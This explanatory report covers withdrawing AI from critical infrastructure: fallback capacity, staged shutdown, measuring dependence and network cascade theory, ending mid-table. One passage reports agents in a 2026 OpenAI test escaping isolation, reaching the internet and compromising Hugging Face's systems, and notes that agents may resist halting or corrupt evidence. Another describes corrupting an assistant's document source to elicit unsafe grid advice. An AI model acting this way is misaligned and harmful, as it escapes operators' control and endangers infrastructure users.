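# Withdrawing AI from Critical Infrastructure: Fallback, Staged Shutdown and the Limits of Reversal

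## What it means to withdraw AI from critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the services whose loss would quickly endanger life, safety or the economy, such as electricity, water, health care, payments and transport. The organisations that run these services have used statistical models and automatic controls for many years. More recently they have added machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Withdrawing an AI system from one of these services means removing the system while keeping the service running. People or other systems take over the AI's work, so that a hospital goes on admitting patients and pumps go on filling a reservoir.

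Withdrawing AI from critical infrastructure is harder than removing software from an office. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI security from Australia's science agency CSIRO, point out that infrastructure services depend on one another in complicated ways, run partly on old equipment and tolerate little failure. A water utility has to keep pumping while it replaces a troublesome program, whereas an office can switch one off on Friday and wait until Monday to look for another.

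Much of the physical work relies on operational technology, the computers that run equipment. For example, a controller might read the water level in a tank from a sensor and open a valve when the level drops. Engineers usually picture these computers as a stack, with sensors and valves at the bottom, then local controllers, then the systems operators use to supervise a process or a whole site, and the company's business network at the top. According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US and six other countries, predictive machine-learning models typically work in the operational layers and language models in the business layers. The effect of withdrawing a model depends on its layer. A language model that drafts maintenance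 reports can be unavailable for a week without affecting a valve, while losing a model inside a controller may have physical effects within seconds.

### Three roles for AI

In some cases, AI only advises an operator. CISA describes a hypothetical model that studies a generator's sensor readings and predicts failures 30 days ahead, so that crews can schedule repairs. Such a model only needs to read data and cannot control the generator. If it is withdrawn, the generator keeps running and crews go back to inspecting it on fixed dates.

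AI may also act under supervision. A water utility might let an AI adjust the chlorine dose within limits its engineers set, and require a person's approval for anything outside them. CISA recommends such safety thresholds and points of human intervention wherever an AI updates control logic.

Finally, AI may control equipment directly. Some controllers already run small, pre-trained models that balance loads or hold a process in a known safe state, without a person approving each adjustment. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

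An AI system can have more influence over infrastructure than its official role suggests. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant only gives advice on incidents, maintenance and operating decisions. An attacker corrupts a source of documents the assistant uses. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure, and an operator with too many alarms and too little time accepts it. Anyone planning a withdrawal therefore needs to know what permissions the AI holds, how often staff overrule it, and what they would do without it.

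In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose choosing the mode of human oversight for each sector according to the complexity of the task, the level of risk and the severity of the consequences. They argue that AI built for statistically predictable uncertainty struggles with cascading failures, where one failure causes others in the parts or systems that depend on it. If they are right, operators may most need to remove an AI during a wider crisis, when spare staff are hardest to find.

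### On site or through a provider

Where the AI runs largely determines who can remove it. If it runs on site, on the operator's own computers, the operator can disconnect it and no outside company can switch it off overnight. If it is reached through a provider, it runs in that company's data centre and the operator sends it requests over a network. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on British financial regulation, notes that the version behind such a connection may change without notice and that users cannot inspect how it works. Some industrial devices fall between the two because their built-in AI may need an internet connection. CISA advises buyers to ask whether a product can run without the vendor's cloud and to ensure that they can turn off its AI features themselves.

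Withdrawal is more complicated for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by using other software. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the underlying processors and the electricity supply. The program's server and the model's servers are usually run by different firms. A utility that uses an agent may directly control only the tool connections and perhaps the program's server.

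### Why stopping is not withdrawing

Withdrawing AI from critical infrastructure means keeping the service running as well as stopping the AI. For some machines, this difference hardly matters. Perez, a law professor, begins with the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press. It is generally safe to use because riders can walk the rest of the way. At a chemical plant, however, an abrupt halt can cause the release that operators want to prevent, so trained staff shut the plant down in sequence. On a railway, halting one train affects others across the network. AI agents bring further difficulties because several firms share control of them and a capable agent may act to defeat an attempt to halt it.

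Successfully stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Instructions it issued earlier may still take effect, and its messages, payments and database entries remain. If an agent has rearranged a hospital's operating schedule, someone still has to find the changes and decide which to keep after the agent is cut off.

Shutting down an AI system can also leave the service worse off, even when the shutdown works as intended. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) addresses this problem for armed forces that rely on commercial models. A system that "fails closed", meaning that it shuts off when a model is unavailable or restricted, may be safer than one that carries on regardless, but it is brittle if nothing can replace it. The paper proposes designing for replacement from the start, so that the user can switch to another model or continue in a reduced mode. The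 point has more force for infrastructure, because turning off the software does not by itself make a ventilator ward or a city's water supply safe. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems in a "safe state" but, as Perez observes, does not define the term.

### Reasons for withdrawal, and how much warning they give

There are at least five reasons to withdraw an AI, and the time available to prepare differs a good deal between them.

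How much warning an operator gets of a malfunction depends mostly on what the operator monitors. A crash is obvious at once. It is harder to notice what Shelby calls silent degradation, in which a model keeps answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse. For example, if a firm gradually takes on a new kind of customer, its credit-scoring model may become increasingly inaccurate while every measure of availability looks healthy. An operator who regularly compares the outputs with known cases may catch the decline early, but one who checks only that the system is running will probably not learn of it until it has caused damage.

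**Misaligned behaviour** occurs when an AI pursues something other than what its developers or operators intended. There may be no warning, and Perez adds that the system can corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. An infrastructure operator would likewise have to identify which AI was causing the problem before withdrawing it.

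In a **compromise**, an attacker gains control of the AI or of something it relies on, and the first visible sign may come long afterwards. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict*, CISA has warned that adversaries are already embedded in US critical systems and telecommunications networks. An operator should therefore allow for the possibility that the compromise predates the plan for handling it.

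**Government order.** A government order can leave customers only hours to prepare. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), relying in part on a source at Anthropic, reports that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and set a deadline of 90 minutes. A formal letter followed at about 5.30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Customers had at most nine hours' notice, and only if somebody told them about the order. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable by 1 July. A fallback for that model might have had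 to last 19 days.

**Loss of the provider.** A company can announce a product's retirement months ahead, but an outage or a severed cable comes without notice. CISA asks operators to plan for sudden loss. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, summarises CISA's assumption that telecommunications, the internet and vendors may all be unreliable in a crisis.

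Why the operator must act quickly depends on the reason for the withdrawal. After a government order or the loss of a provider, the AI may have been working well, and the operator has to replace the work it did. After a compromise or misaligned behaviour, a harmful system stays connected for as long as an orderly removal takes. A plan that assumes months of notice will not help in either situation.

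### What a withdrawal requires

Any withdrawal plan needs to define minimum service, the lowest level of service an operator must maintain during an interruption. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance on isolating vital systems from other networks during a cyberattack, describes a practical way to set that level. Operators first identify their critical customers, such as military sites and other essential services, and then set a delivery target based on those customers' needs, in megawatts of power or millions of gallons of water a day.

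Dependence is how far, and for how long, a service falls below its minimum level when the operator removes the AI. In an invented example, a water utility normally delivers 100 million gallons a day and has a minimum of 40 million. Without the AI that schedules its pumps, staff can deliver only 30 million gallons a day for the first two days and 60 million a day after that. The utility's dependence is a shortfall of 10 million gallons a day for two days. If staff could deliver 45 million from the first hour, the utility would not be dependent on the AI, even though it would be delivering less than half its normal supply. Dependence therefore differs from heavy use, since a company may use dozens of AI tools and depend on only one of them.

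Fallback capacity keeps the shortfall small. It consists of the staff, tools, skills and equipment that can deliver the service without the AI, and it need not be manual. Shelby sorts AI components by what could replace them. A component is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the service could revert to a reduced or non-AI method, and "irreducible" if losing the component means losing the service. A component's category can change even if the AI does not. A firm that introduces an AI assistant for customers and keeps its call centre has a fallback. If it later cuts the call centre below the size needed to handle the calls, the fallback exists only in the firm's documents, and Shelby calls it fictional. CISA similarly warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the ability to run equipment by hand.

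Staged shutdown means removing an AI system function by function, in a planned order, with a check after each step. The closest official model is a plan for cutting network connections, which the Australian Signals Directorate sketches for a fictitious electricity transmission company. The company first disables access for remote workers, then remote access from its own premises, then all links between office and operational systems, then the less important links to other operational networks, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. It defines the trigger for each step in advance. The agency also recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some of them may miss a dependency. The guidance is about attackers, but it is directly relevant to AI because a plant that isolates itself also loses every AI it reaches through an outside provider,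 whether or not anyone planned for that.

### The dispute over reversal

People disagree about how much of this to build and how soon. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that protections must go in now, before reversing course becomes too difficult and costly. They expect AI gradually to displace human labour, which would leave people fewer opportunities to intervene. As a precedent, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats since. They add that AI itself depends on the power, water and telecommunications that it helps to manage. They warn of a point of no return, after which nobody can withdraw AI within an acceptable time or cost.

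Others expect AI to make infrastructure more reliable. In *Concept Note*, a proposal from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Sheh and Stanley (2026) write that infrastructure will increasingly rely on AI to meet demand for safety, reliability and efficiency, though they make adoption conditional on the systems being trustworthy. Consultants go further: McKinsey's *Stable, secure, and scalable* describes a future in which systems repair common faults themselves and people step in only when something truly new happens, and Deloitte's *AI for infrastructure resilience* presents AI as a way to shorten recovery times. Both firms sell advice on adopting AI, so their expectations deserve less weight than measurements would. If those expectations are correct, though, keeping a trained crew ready for very rare failures looks wasteful.

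The two views are closer than they first appear, because McKinsey still has people handling novel conditions, where Sharma and Pursiainen expect AI to struggle. It remains unclear whether people who no longer do the routine work could still do the difficult work, and whether it is worth paying to make sure they can. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that people can be able to stop an AI and still face strong pressure to keep it running. A withdrawal is therefore credible only if those in charge could carry it out and would choose to do so when the time came.

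Nine kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Surveys and audits can count the operators who use AI and those who report having a fallback, but they cannot easily establish whether those fallbacks are real. Network theory can explain how the loss of one component spreads to others, given assumptions about how closely the systems depend on each other. Economic and mathematical models can identify when reversal becomes too expensive, and engineering analysis can work out what would take over each function and in what order to remove the AI. Power companies' experience with black start, which means restarting a power system after a blackout without outside power, is a guide to what recovery from a total loss requires. Experiments can measure what people can still do without the automation they are used to. The most direct evidence comes from AI services that companies have withdrawn or that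 have failed, but these cases are recent. Older reports on infrastructure that staff ran by hand, and on technologies that whole industries removed, cover longer periods but mostly involve no AI. Laws and official documents establish who may order a withdrawal and who must keep a fallback, but not whether the fallback would work.

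## Surveys and audits: how dependence on AI is measured

Most surveys of AI in infrastructure record whether companies use it and for what. Operators cannot plan to remove a system without knowing that it is there, so this information is useful for withdrawal, but it does not measure dependence. If two water utilities schedule their pumps with the same software, a survey that counts adopters records them identically, even if only one still employs people who can schedule pumps without it.

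### What operators report

In April 2026 Deloitte asked executives at 60 US utilities about 20 possible uses of AI. According to the trade magazine T&D World, all 60 companies are investor-owned, and together they operate in more than 40 states. For 19 of the 20 uses, more companies had deployed AI than were piloting it. AI use was highest in infrastructure maintenance (35% to 52% of respondents, depending on the task) and lowest in planning and design (32% to 37%).

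These percentages are less precise than they look. If all 60 companies answered, each one accounts for 1.7 percentage points, so the gap between 35% and 32% is two companies. Even if Deloitte had drawn its sample at random, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The sample also leaves out city-owned utilities and cooperatives, which may buy and run AI differently.

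Other surveys of the same industry give different figures, largely because they ask different questions. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of utilities use AI to forecast energy demand and 53% use it for predictive maintenance and equipment monitoring. Utility Dive reports that National Grid Partners, the investment arm of the utility National Grid, surveyed 166 utility leaders in 2025. According to Enlit World, 96% of them called AI a strategic focus, a figure that measures intention rather than how much AI their companies have installed. The same leaders named a skills gap as the main obstacle to deployment. That gap could also hinder withdrawal, because removing AI safely requires people who understand it.

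S&P Global asked energy and utility companies which kinds of AI they had "fully integrated" across the organisation. Generative AI came first at 35%, followed by AI agents at 27% and rules-based AI at 24%. This order is surprising, since rules-based software is by far the oldest. The reason may be that every employee with a licence can use a chatbot, whereas a rules engine is used in one control room. If so, "fully integrated" measures how many people can open a tool rather than how badly the service would suffer without it.

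For finance, Shelby cites a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024. Around three quarters of British financial firms already used AI, and another tenth expected to within three years. About a sixth of the uses involved foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Most uses included some automated decision-making, but only a small fraction were fully autonomous. The figures have probably risen in the two years since the survey.

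Official audits have one advantage over surveys because a regulator can compel an answer. Even so, New York's experience suggests that governments often start with very little information. The state comptroller's audit covered AI in four agencies, including the Department of Transportation and the Department of Motor Vehicles, from January 2019 to November 2024. Government Technology reports that the auditors judged central guidance and oversight inadequate and found that the state had no inventory of the AI it was using.

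The state's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, has since begun its own inventory. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that the inquiry opened on 17 September 2026 and covers gas, water and electric utilities. The commission ordered each utility to list every use of AI in its operations and to disclose its policies and procedures. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* reports that the regulators said they did this because they did not know how much AI the utilities were running. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI. The first filings were due after 60 days, in mid-November.

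A complete list would be better evidence than any of the surveys because it would cover every utility in the state, not just those that chose to reply. But it would only show where utilities use AI. To learn how much they depend on it, the commission would also have to ask when each utility last ran the service with the AI off, for how long, and how much it delivered.

### How far AI has entered operations

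Pendleton and colleagues go further than the surveys, concluding after a year of research that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that few guardrails have appeared so far. They contrast a bank, where a failed model might send an unnecessary fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where a failed control system might cut off power or water.

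Whether AI is essential to a system depends on what it does there. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025), by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, sorts the uses of AI in electricity into four groups: detecting faults, predicting demand or equipment failure, helping to optimise and control the grid, and handling business tasks such as customer service. It found that companies were still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation, for safety reasons. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) described grids and factories moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, the cycle in which a system reads its sensors, decides and acts. Lee runs Dragos, a firm that sells security for industrial systems, and so has a commercial interest in raising the alarm. The two accounts are compatible because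 Lee is mostly describing early adopters, and while some sites have handed control to AI, many more use it to advise.

One of the laboratory's examples shows why the benefits of an AI are a poor guide to dependence on it. Entergy Louisiana, an electric utility, uses AI to predict from smart meter data which transformers are close to failing, so crews can replace them first. The system also reroutes power around faults. Stewart and colleagues report that it has prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption, or about 90 minutes per outage. If Entergy withdrew the AI, some outages of this kind would presumably occur over the following months as old transformers failed. Customers would notice the loss of automatic rerouting sooner, at the next fault. But most of the grid would stay on, and the company could go back to replacing transformers by age or after they broke.

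In other cases, losing the AI would mainly cost money. Santee Cooper, a state-owned power and water utility in South Carolina, is adopting Google's AI weather forecasts to predict electricity demand. Its chief financial officer told journalists that an error of one degree can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and that a shortfall on a very cold or hot day can cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. Without the AI, Santee Cooper could return to the traditional weather models it has relied on until now, as long as it keeps them running and employs people who know how to use them. It would probably pay more for power, but its customers would still have electricity.

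### Measuring the service without the AI

To measure dependence, an operator needs to know the minimum service and how long people can tolerate less. British financial regulators call this limit an impact tolerance, meaning the longest or most severe disruption a service can bear before the harm becomes unacceptable. A bank might decide that customers can manage without card payments for two hours. Many British financial firms are legally required to set impact tolerances, but a water company or hospital could set them in the same way.

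The operator then has to estimate the time to substitute, which runs from the loss of the AI until a replacement works properly. For a cloud model, signing a contract with another provider may take less time than connecting the new model to the operator's data, testing it and training staff. If the time to substitute exceeds the impact tolerance, the operator needs another way to keep the service at its minimum level until the replacement is ready.

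When AI is withdrawn, staff often have to take over its work, so it helps to know what share of the work they can do unaided. Suppose a hospital reads 200 scans a day with the help of AI, and its radiologists could read 120 a day alone. Their unaided share is 60%, which is enough if 100 of the scans are urgent and the rest can be postponed, but not if 150 are urgent. The figure of 120 needs to come from a trial rather than the radiologists' own estimate, because experiments on automation have found that people can lose skills they no longer practise.

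A second invented example combines these quantities. A water utility with a minimum service of 70% of normal supply has to withdraw the AI that runs its pumps and valves. For the first 4 hours, the operators on shift can deliver only 40%. Extra staff then arrive and raise supply to 60% for the next 20 hours. By then, crews are running enough pumping stations by hand to deliver 75%, which the utility can sustain.

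| Time after withdrawal | Supply | Gap below the 70% minimum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 hours | 40% | 30 points | 120 point-hours |
| Next 20 hours | 60% | 10 points | 200 point-hours |
| From hour 24 | 75% | none | 0 |

Multiplying each gap by the hours it lasts and adding the results gives a total shortfall of 320 percentage-point-hours, or D = ∫ max(0, m − s(t)) dt, where m is the minimum service and s(t) is the service delivered at time t. The "max" prevents service above the minimum from offsetting shortfalls at other times. Delivering 75% on the second day therefore does not reduce the total, because people who went without water on the first day did not get it back.

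The total is useful for comparing remedies. If the extra staff arrived after one hour instead of four, the shortfall would drop from 320 point-hours to 260. If the crews finished taking over the stations by hour 12 instead of hour 24, it would drop to 200. In this case, money is better spent on speeding up the slower phase, even though the gap is smaller then. But the total can mislead, because very different failures can produce the same number. A complete loss of water for about four and a half hours also comes to 320 point-hours, as does a 10-point gap lasting 32 hours, but hospitals and fire crews would experience them very differently. An operator should therefore also report the deepest gap and the time spent below the minimum, which here are 30 points and 24 hours. If the utility's impact tolerance is 12 hours below the minimum, it has failed, even though it recovers within a day.

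Now suppose a neighbouring utility uses the same AI but has cut its field crews to save money. It too delivers 40% for the first 4 hours. Its output then rises to 55% and stays there, because it has no one to send to the remaining stations. After 24 hours its shortfall is 420 point-hours, about a third more than the first utility's. After a week it is 2,580, while the first utility's is still 320. If the AI were unavailable for 19 days, as Anthropic's Fable model was in June 2026, the second utility's shortfall would reach 6,900, and its output would stay below the minimum until it hired and trained people or got its AI back.

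Both utilities could truthfully tell a survey that they use AI and have a manual fallback. A four-hour drill would not distinguish them either, since they perform identically for that long. Only a test long enough to exhaust the first shift and call on the field crews would do so.

### Shelby's tiers

Few operators could run such a test on every AI system they own, so they need a way to choose which ones to test. Shelby proposes sorting systems into four tiers based on criticality, meaning how much an important service would suffer if the AI failed, and on whether anything could take over the AI's work.

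| Tier | Criticality | If the AI is lost | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Nothing can take over | Tell the board, plan an exit, and work to make replacement possible |
| 2 | High | Another model or a reduced method can take over | Set an impact tolerance and rehearse the switch |
| 3 | Low | Nothing can take over | Contain the system and watch for it spreading into critical services |
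| 4 | Low | Another model can take over | Apply ordinary monitoring |

A system can change tiers through decisions that have little to do with AI. In one of Shelby's illustrative cases, a bank replaces the fixed rules it uses to monitor payments for suspicious activity with a machine-learning model. The model belongs in Tier 2 if the bank keeps the old rules up to date, but moves to Tier 1 if the bank scraps them. The bank may not notice the move, because the model works as well as before. The case also suggests that Pendleton and colleagues' banking example, an unneeded fraud alert, is too mild. A faulty monitoring model could hold up legitimate payments across the bank or let criminal ones through.

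The tiers are only as accurate as the operator's beliefs about its fallbacks. In Shelby's view, a fictional fallback, one that exists only on paper, is not a control. Many organisations cite human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby accepts this only if the operator has enough people for the job, they can still do it without the AI, and they practise often enough to stay able. The second water utility fails the first condition because it no longer has the crews its plan for manual operation requires. Even if the plan is excellent, the pump-control AI belongs in Tier 1, regardless of the utility's records.

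Shelby supports the claim with reasoning and stylised cases but does not measure how many real fallbacks would fail. The claim is still hard to dispute for any service that must run continuously, because a plan alone cannot operate the equipment. Disagreement is likely to be over how much practice is enough and who should pay for it.

The scheme has weaknesses. It rates criticality only as high or low, and the sorting rests on judgement. Shelby acknowledges this and suggests that a numerical score for the time and effort of replacement could follow. The four tiers also do not cover a low-criticality system whose work could revert to a manual method, although Tier 4 seems the natural place for it.

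The scheme also exposes a problem with the New York inquiry, in which the Public Service Commission intends to judge utilities' policies against commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. Shelby argues that these frameworks mostly cover whether an AI system is trustworthy (accurate, fair, well documented and properly supervised), not whether the service would survive without it. The second water utility could score very well if its AI is accurate and its paperwork complete. Shelby adds that different departments usually handle the two questions and rarely share records, so a company may never notice that it has answered only one.

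### When the AI stays on but gets worse

The water example assumes that everybody knows when the AI has gone, but a model that degrades silently keeps producing answers, so people may not notice. Engineers of large computer networks call a similar problem grey failure, where a component is neither fully working nor fully broken. Shelby argues that AI normally fails this way.

An impact tolerance measured only in hours of outage does not cover a model that keeps running but becomes inaccurate. Shelby therefore proposes that operators also decide in advance how inaccurate a model must become before they treat it as failed and start the fallback. They can check for this by testing the model on known cases and watching for changes in its input data.

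A hypothetical utility uses AI to detect leaks from changes in water pressure. When new, the model finds 90% of leaks. The utility then replaces many of its iron pipes with plastic ones, which changes the pressure patterns, and the model finds only 60%, though it still reports every minute. To catch the decline, engineers open hydrants at ten places each month to imitate leaks, and treat the model as failed if it detects fewer than eight. By chance alone, a healthy model would fail this test in about 7% of months, and the degraded model would pass it in about 17%. The utility would do better to imitate more leaks, or to wait for two bad months in a row if it can tolerate the delay.

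The method is harder to apply to a model that runs on a provider's servers, because the provider can change the version without notice and make last month's result worthless. Logs are another difficulty. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who believes most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, though Lee makes a similar complaint about industrial sites in general. If the expert is right, many utilities that noticed a decline would struggle to work out when it began or which past decisions to check.

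Silent degradation also distorts the surveys, because an executive will report a successful deployment if no one has noticed that the leak detector's performance has dropped from 90% to 60%.

### Dependence on a few providers

A company can classify every AI system correctly and still miss a risk that is visible only when the systems are considered together. In another of Shelby's cases, a single outside provider supplies the model behind a bank's customer assistant, several office tools and a system that reads documents from new customers. The bank might manage without any one of these, but losing the provider would disable them all at once, and their fallbacks might need the same staff. Shelby recommends assessing each provider as a whole, as well as each use.

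Santee Cooper may be moving towards this position. It is adopting Google's tools for weather forecasting and financial planning, and is distributing several hundred licences for Google's Gemini Enterprise across the organisation. It also plans to have AI agents carry out some processes autonomously, but declined to tell journalists which. Nothing in the public record shows that it depends on Google for minimum service, but outsiders cannot rule this out without knowing what the agents will do.

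Concentration across a whole sector is even harder to see. Suppose ten water utilities buy pump software from five vendors, two utilities per vendor, and four of the vendors build on the same company's model. Eight of the ten utilities then rely on that company, although they buy from different vendors and their contracts may not mention it. If six of those eight could meet their minimum service by hand, a failure of the model would push the other two below that minimum. The sector's concentration of use would be 80%, and its concentration of dependence would be 20%. A regulator needs both figures, and it can calculate the second only if it knows which fallbacks work. Shelby notes that no single firm can make this assessment, because it cannot see what the others rely on. How a shared failure would then spread between services is a question for network theory.

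### AI inside purchased products

All of these measurements start from a list of the AI systems in use, and such lists are probably incomplete. According to Stewart and colleagues, an electric utility may build an AI system itself, buy a tool that already contains AI, or install devices such as smart meters that run AI on their own chips. Large utilities have test facilities and research partners, while smaller ones usually buy their systems and often lack the bargaining power to make a supplier change its product. Smaller utilities, which have the fewest staff to fall back on, may therefore also know the least about what is in the products they buy.

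Smart meters show how large the gap could become. The meter maker Itron is adding AI-capable processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. Possible uses include forecasting local demand, adjusting voltage and detecting faults. A utility executive asked whether the company uses AI might think of the chatbot it introduced last year and forget the meters. Shelby says banks' records have gaps for a similar reason, because AI often arrives inside a vendor's product or through a project team without anyone adding it to the register of what each service relies on.

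CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a 2024 workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that infrastructure companies have long used commercial security software that relies on AI to detect attacks. Whether such software appears in an inventory depends on how AI is defined. New York's definition covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for goals that people have set. Read literally, it includes demand forecasts that utilities have produced by computer for decades. A broad definition includes more hidden AI but makes the few systems that matter hard to find in a long list, while a narrow one leaves out systems that operators would struggle without.

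Lee advises companies to document their AI dependencies, to ask vendors what continuity they guarantee, and to keep the ability to operate without AI. An operator can also look for hidden AI by disconnecting a site from outside networks for a day and seeing what stops. This would expose products that send their data to a provider's model, but not AI that runs inside a meter or a pump controller, because those devices would keep working.

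## Network theory: how one failure spreads to other systems

A regulator who knows that eight of ten water utilities rely on one AI model still has to work out how its failure would affect hospitals, telephones and power stations. Network theory approaches that question by representing each system as nodes and links. In a power grid, the nodes are power stations and substations, and the links are the lines between them. Researchers remove some of the nodes and work out which others stop functioning. According to the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), researchers mostly studied single networks until 2010. Since then, many have studied networks that depend on each other, as when power stations need computers to control them and the computers need electricity. Most of these models cover power and communications rather than AI, so their usefulness for planning a withdrawal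 depends on how closely an AI system resembles the components they include.

### How a failure travels between two networks

Much of the later work starts from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010). The paper models two networks of equal size, such as power stations connected by power lines and computer servers connected by data links. Each station depends on one server for control, and that server depends on the same station for electricity, so if either fails, the other fails too.

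The calculation begins by removing a random share of the stations, along with their servers. This may split the grid into separate pieces. In the model, only the largest connected piece still works, so every station outside it fails, along with its server. The lost servers may then split the communications network, where again only the largest connected piece still works. The servers outside it fail, along with their stations. The process repeats until a round causes no new failures.

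In a small invented example, six power stations, numbered 1 to 6, form a ring, and their servers form a chain in the order 5, 3, 1, 2, 4, 6. If station 1 fails, lines still connect the other five, so a grid that needed no servers would lose only one station. But server 1 fails too, which splits the chain into one piece with servers 5 and 3 and another with servers 2, 4 and 6. The smaller piece stops working, and stations 3 and 5 go down with it. No lines connect the remaining stations, 2, 4 and 6. One failure has broken up the whole grid because the two networks have their weak points in different places.

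### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

To find out how much damage such a system can take, Buldyrev and colleagues solved the model for very large random networks, in which each node has k links on average and chance decides where they lead. Let p be the share of nodes left after the initial removal, and P the share still working at the end. In a single network, a surviving node works if at least one of its links leads to the working part, which has a probability of 1 − e^(−kP). So

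P = p(1 − e^(−kP)).

When two networks depend on each other completely, a node needs such a link in its own network and its partner needs one in the other. The probability is therefore squared:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

The square turns a gradual decline into a sudden collapse. When P is small, 1 − e^(−kP) is close to kP, so a single network can keep a small working part as long as pk exceeds 1, and that part shrinks smoothly to nothing as p falls to 1/k. With the square, the right-hand side is roughly pk²P², which is less than P whenever P is small enough. A small working part therefore fails, and the system either keeps a large one or loses everything. Buldyrev and colleagues put the threshold for collapse at p ≈ 2.4554/k, where a share of about 1.2564/k is still working.

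With four links per node, a single network breaks up completely only after losing 75% of its nodes, while two dependent networks break up after one of them loses about 39%. If one loses 35%, about 46% of the nodes still work once the failures stop spreading. At the 39% threshold, 31% still work, and with slightly more damage none do. A single network that lost 39% of its nodes would still have 54% working.

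The collapse can also be slow to appear. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, a review by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), reports simulations of networks with 128,000 nodes and damage at the threshold. The share of nodes still working stays almost level through many rounds of failure and then drops to zero. In a staged shutdown, a check during the level stretch would find the service stable shortly before it collapsed. Operators would learn more by also counting new failures and waiting until they stop. However, the model's rounds have no fixed length, so operators cannot use it to work out how long to wait.

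Hubs, nodes with very many links, normally hold a single network together when nodes fail at random. They offer less protection in the coupled model because a hub may depend on a partner with only one or two links, and the hub then fails as soon as that partner loses them. A utility's best-connected control centre could be just as fragile if it cannot operate without one poorly connected outside service.

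### The Italian blackout of 2003

The usual illustration of the theory is the blackout that hit all of Italy on 28 September 2003. Havlin and colleagues attribute it to the coupling between the power and communications networks. They show a simulated cascade on a map of the Italian grid, rather than a record of that night. They used the real locations of stations and servers, and assumed that each server depended on the nearest station. In the simulation, one station fails and four servers lose power. Three more servers lose their connection to the main network, the stations that depend on them shut down, and the failures continue until they cover more than half of the system.

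Accounts based on the event itself differ. In *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks*, Danziger and Barabási (2022) write that overloads within the transmission network caused the outage, and that the loss of communications then delayed repairs. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) also distinguish prolonging a blackout from spreading it further. They add that grid operators send control signals over private networks, mostly with battery backup, rather than over the public internet.

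More generally, Danziger and Barabási doubt the theory's central mechanism, in which failures cascade back and forth between infrastructures. Telephones and some trains do stop when the power fails, but failures in those networks rarely bring down the grid. After a decade of research on such cascades, they found no convincing evidence of a real one.

Nobody can switch off a country's power stations to study how failures spread, so researchers need a substitute. Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin (2023), in *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks*, describe one that their group tested in the laboratory. They stacked two networks made of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, so that heat from either one warmed the other. As the temperature rose, each network lost its superconductivity gradually when measured separately, but both lost it abruptly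 and together when heat could pass between them. The experiment shows that mutual dependence can cause sudden collapse in a physical system, though it cannot show whether any real infrastructure is coupled that tightly.

### Fallback capacity as weaker coupling

Real networks rarely depend on each other completely. Havlin and colleagues give the example of servers that keep running when the local power station fails because they have emergency power supplies. Coupling strength is the share of nodes in one network that fail when their partners in the other network do, ranging from 0 if no node needs its partner to 1 if every node does.

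*The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (Bashan, Berezin and colleagues, 2012) gives equations for any coupling strength. For random networks with four links per node, these equations give the following results when the same share of nodes fails at random in both networks.

| Coupling strength | Initial loss in each network that destroys both | Share still working just before |
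|---|---|---|
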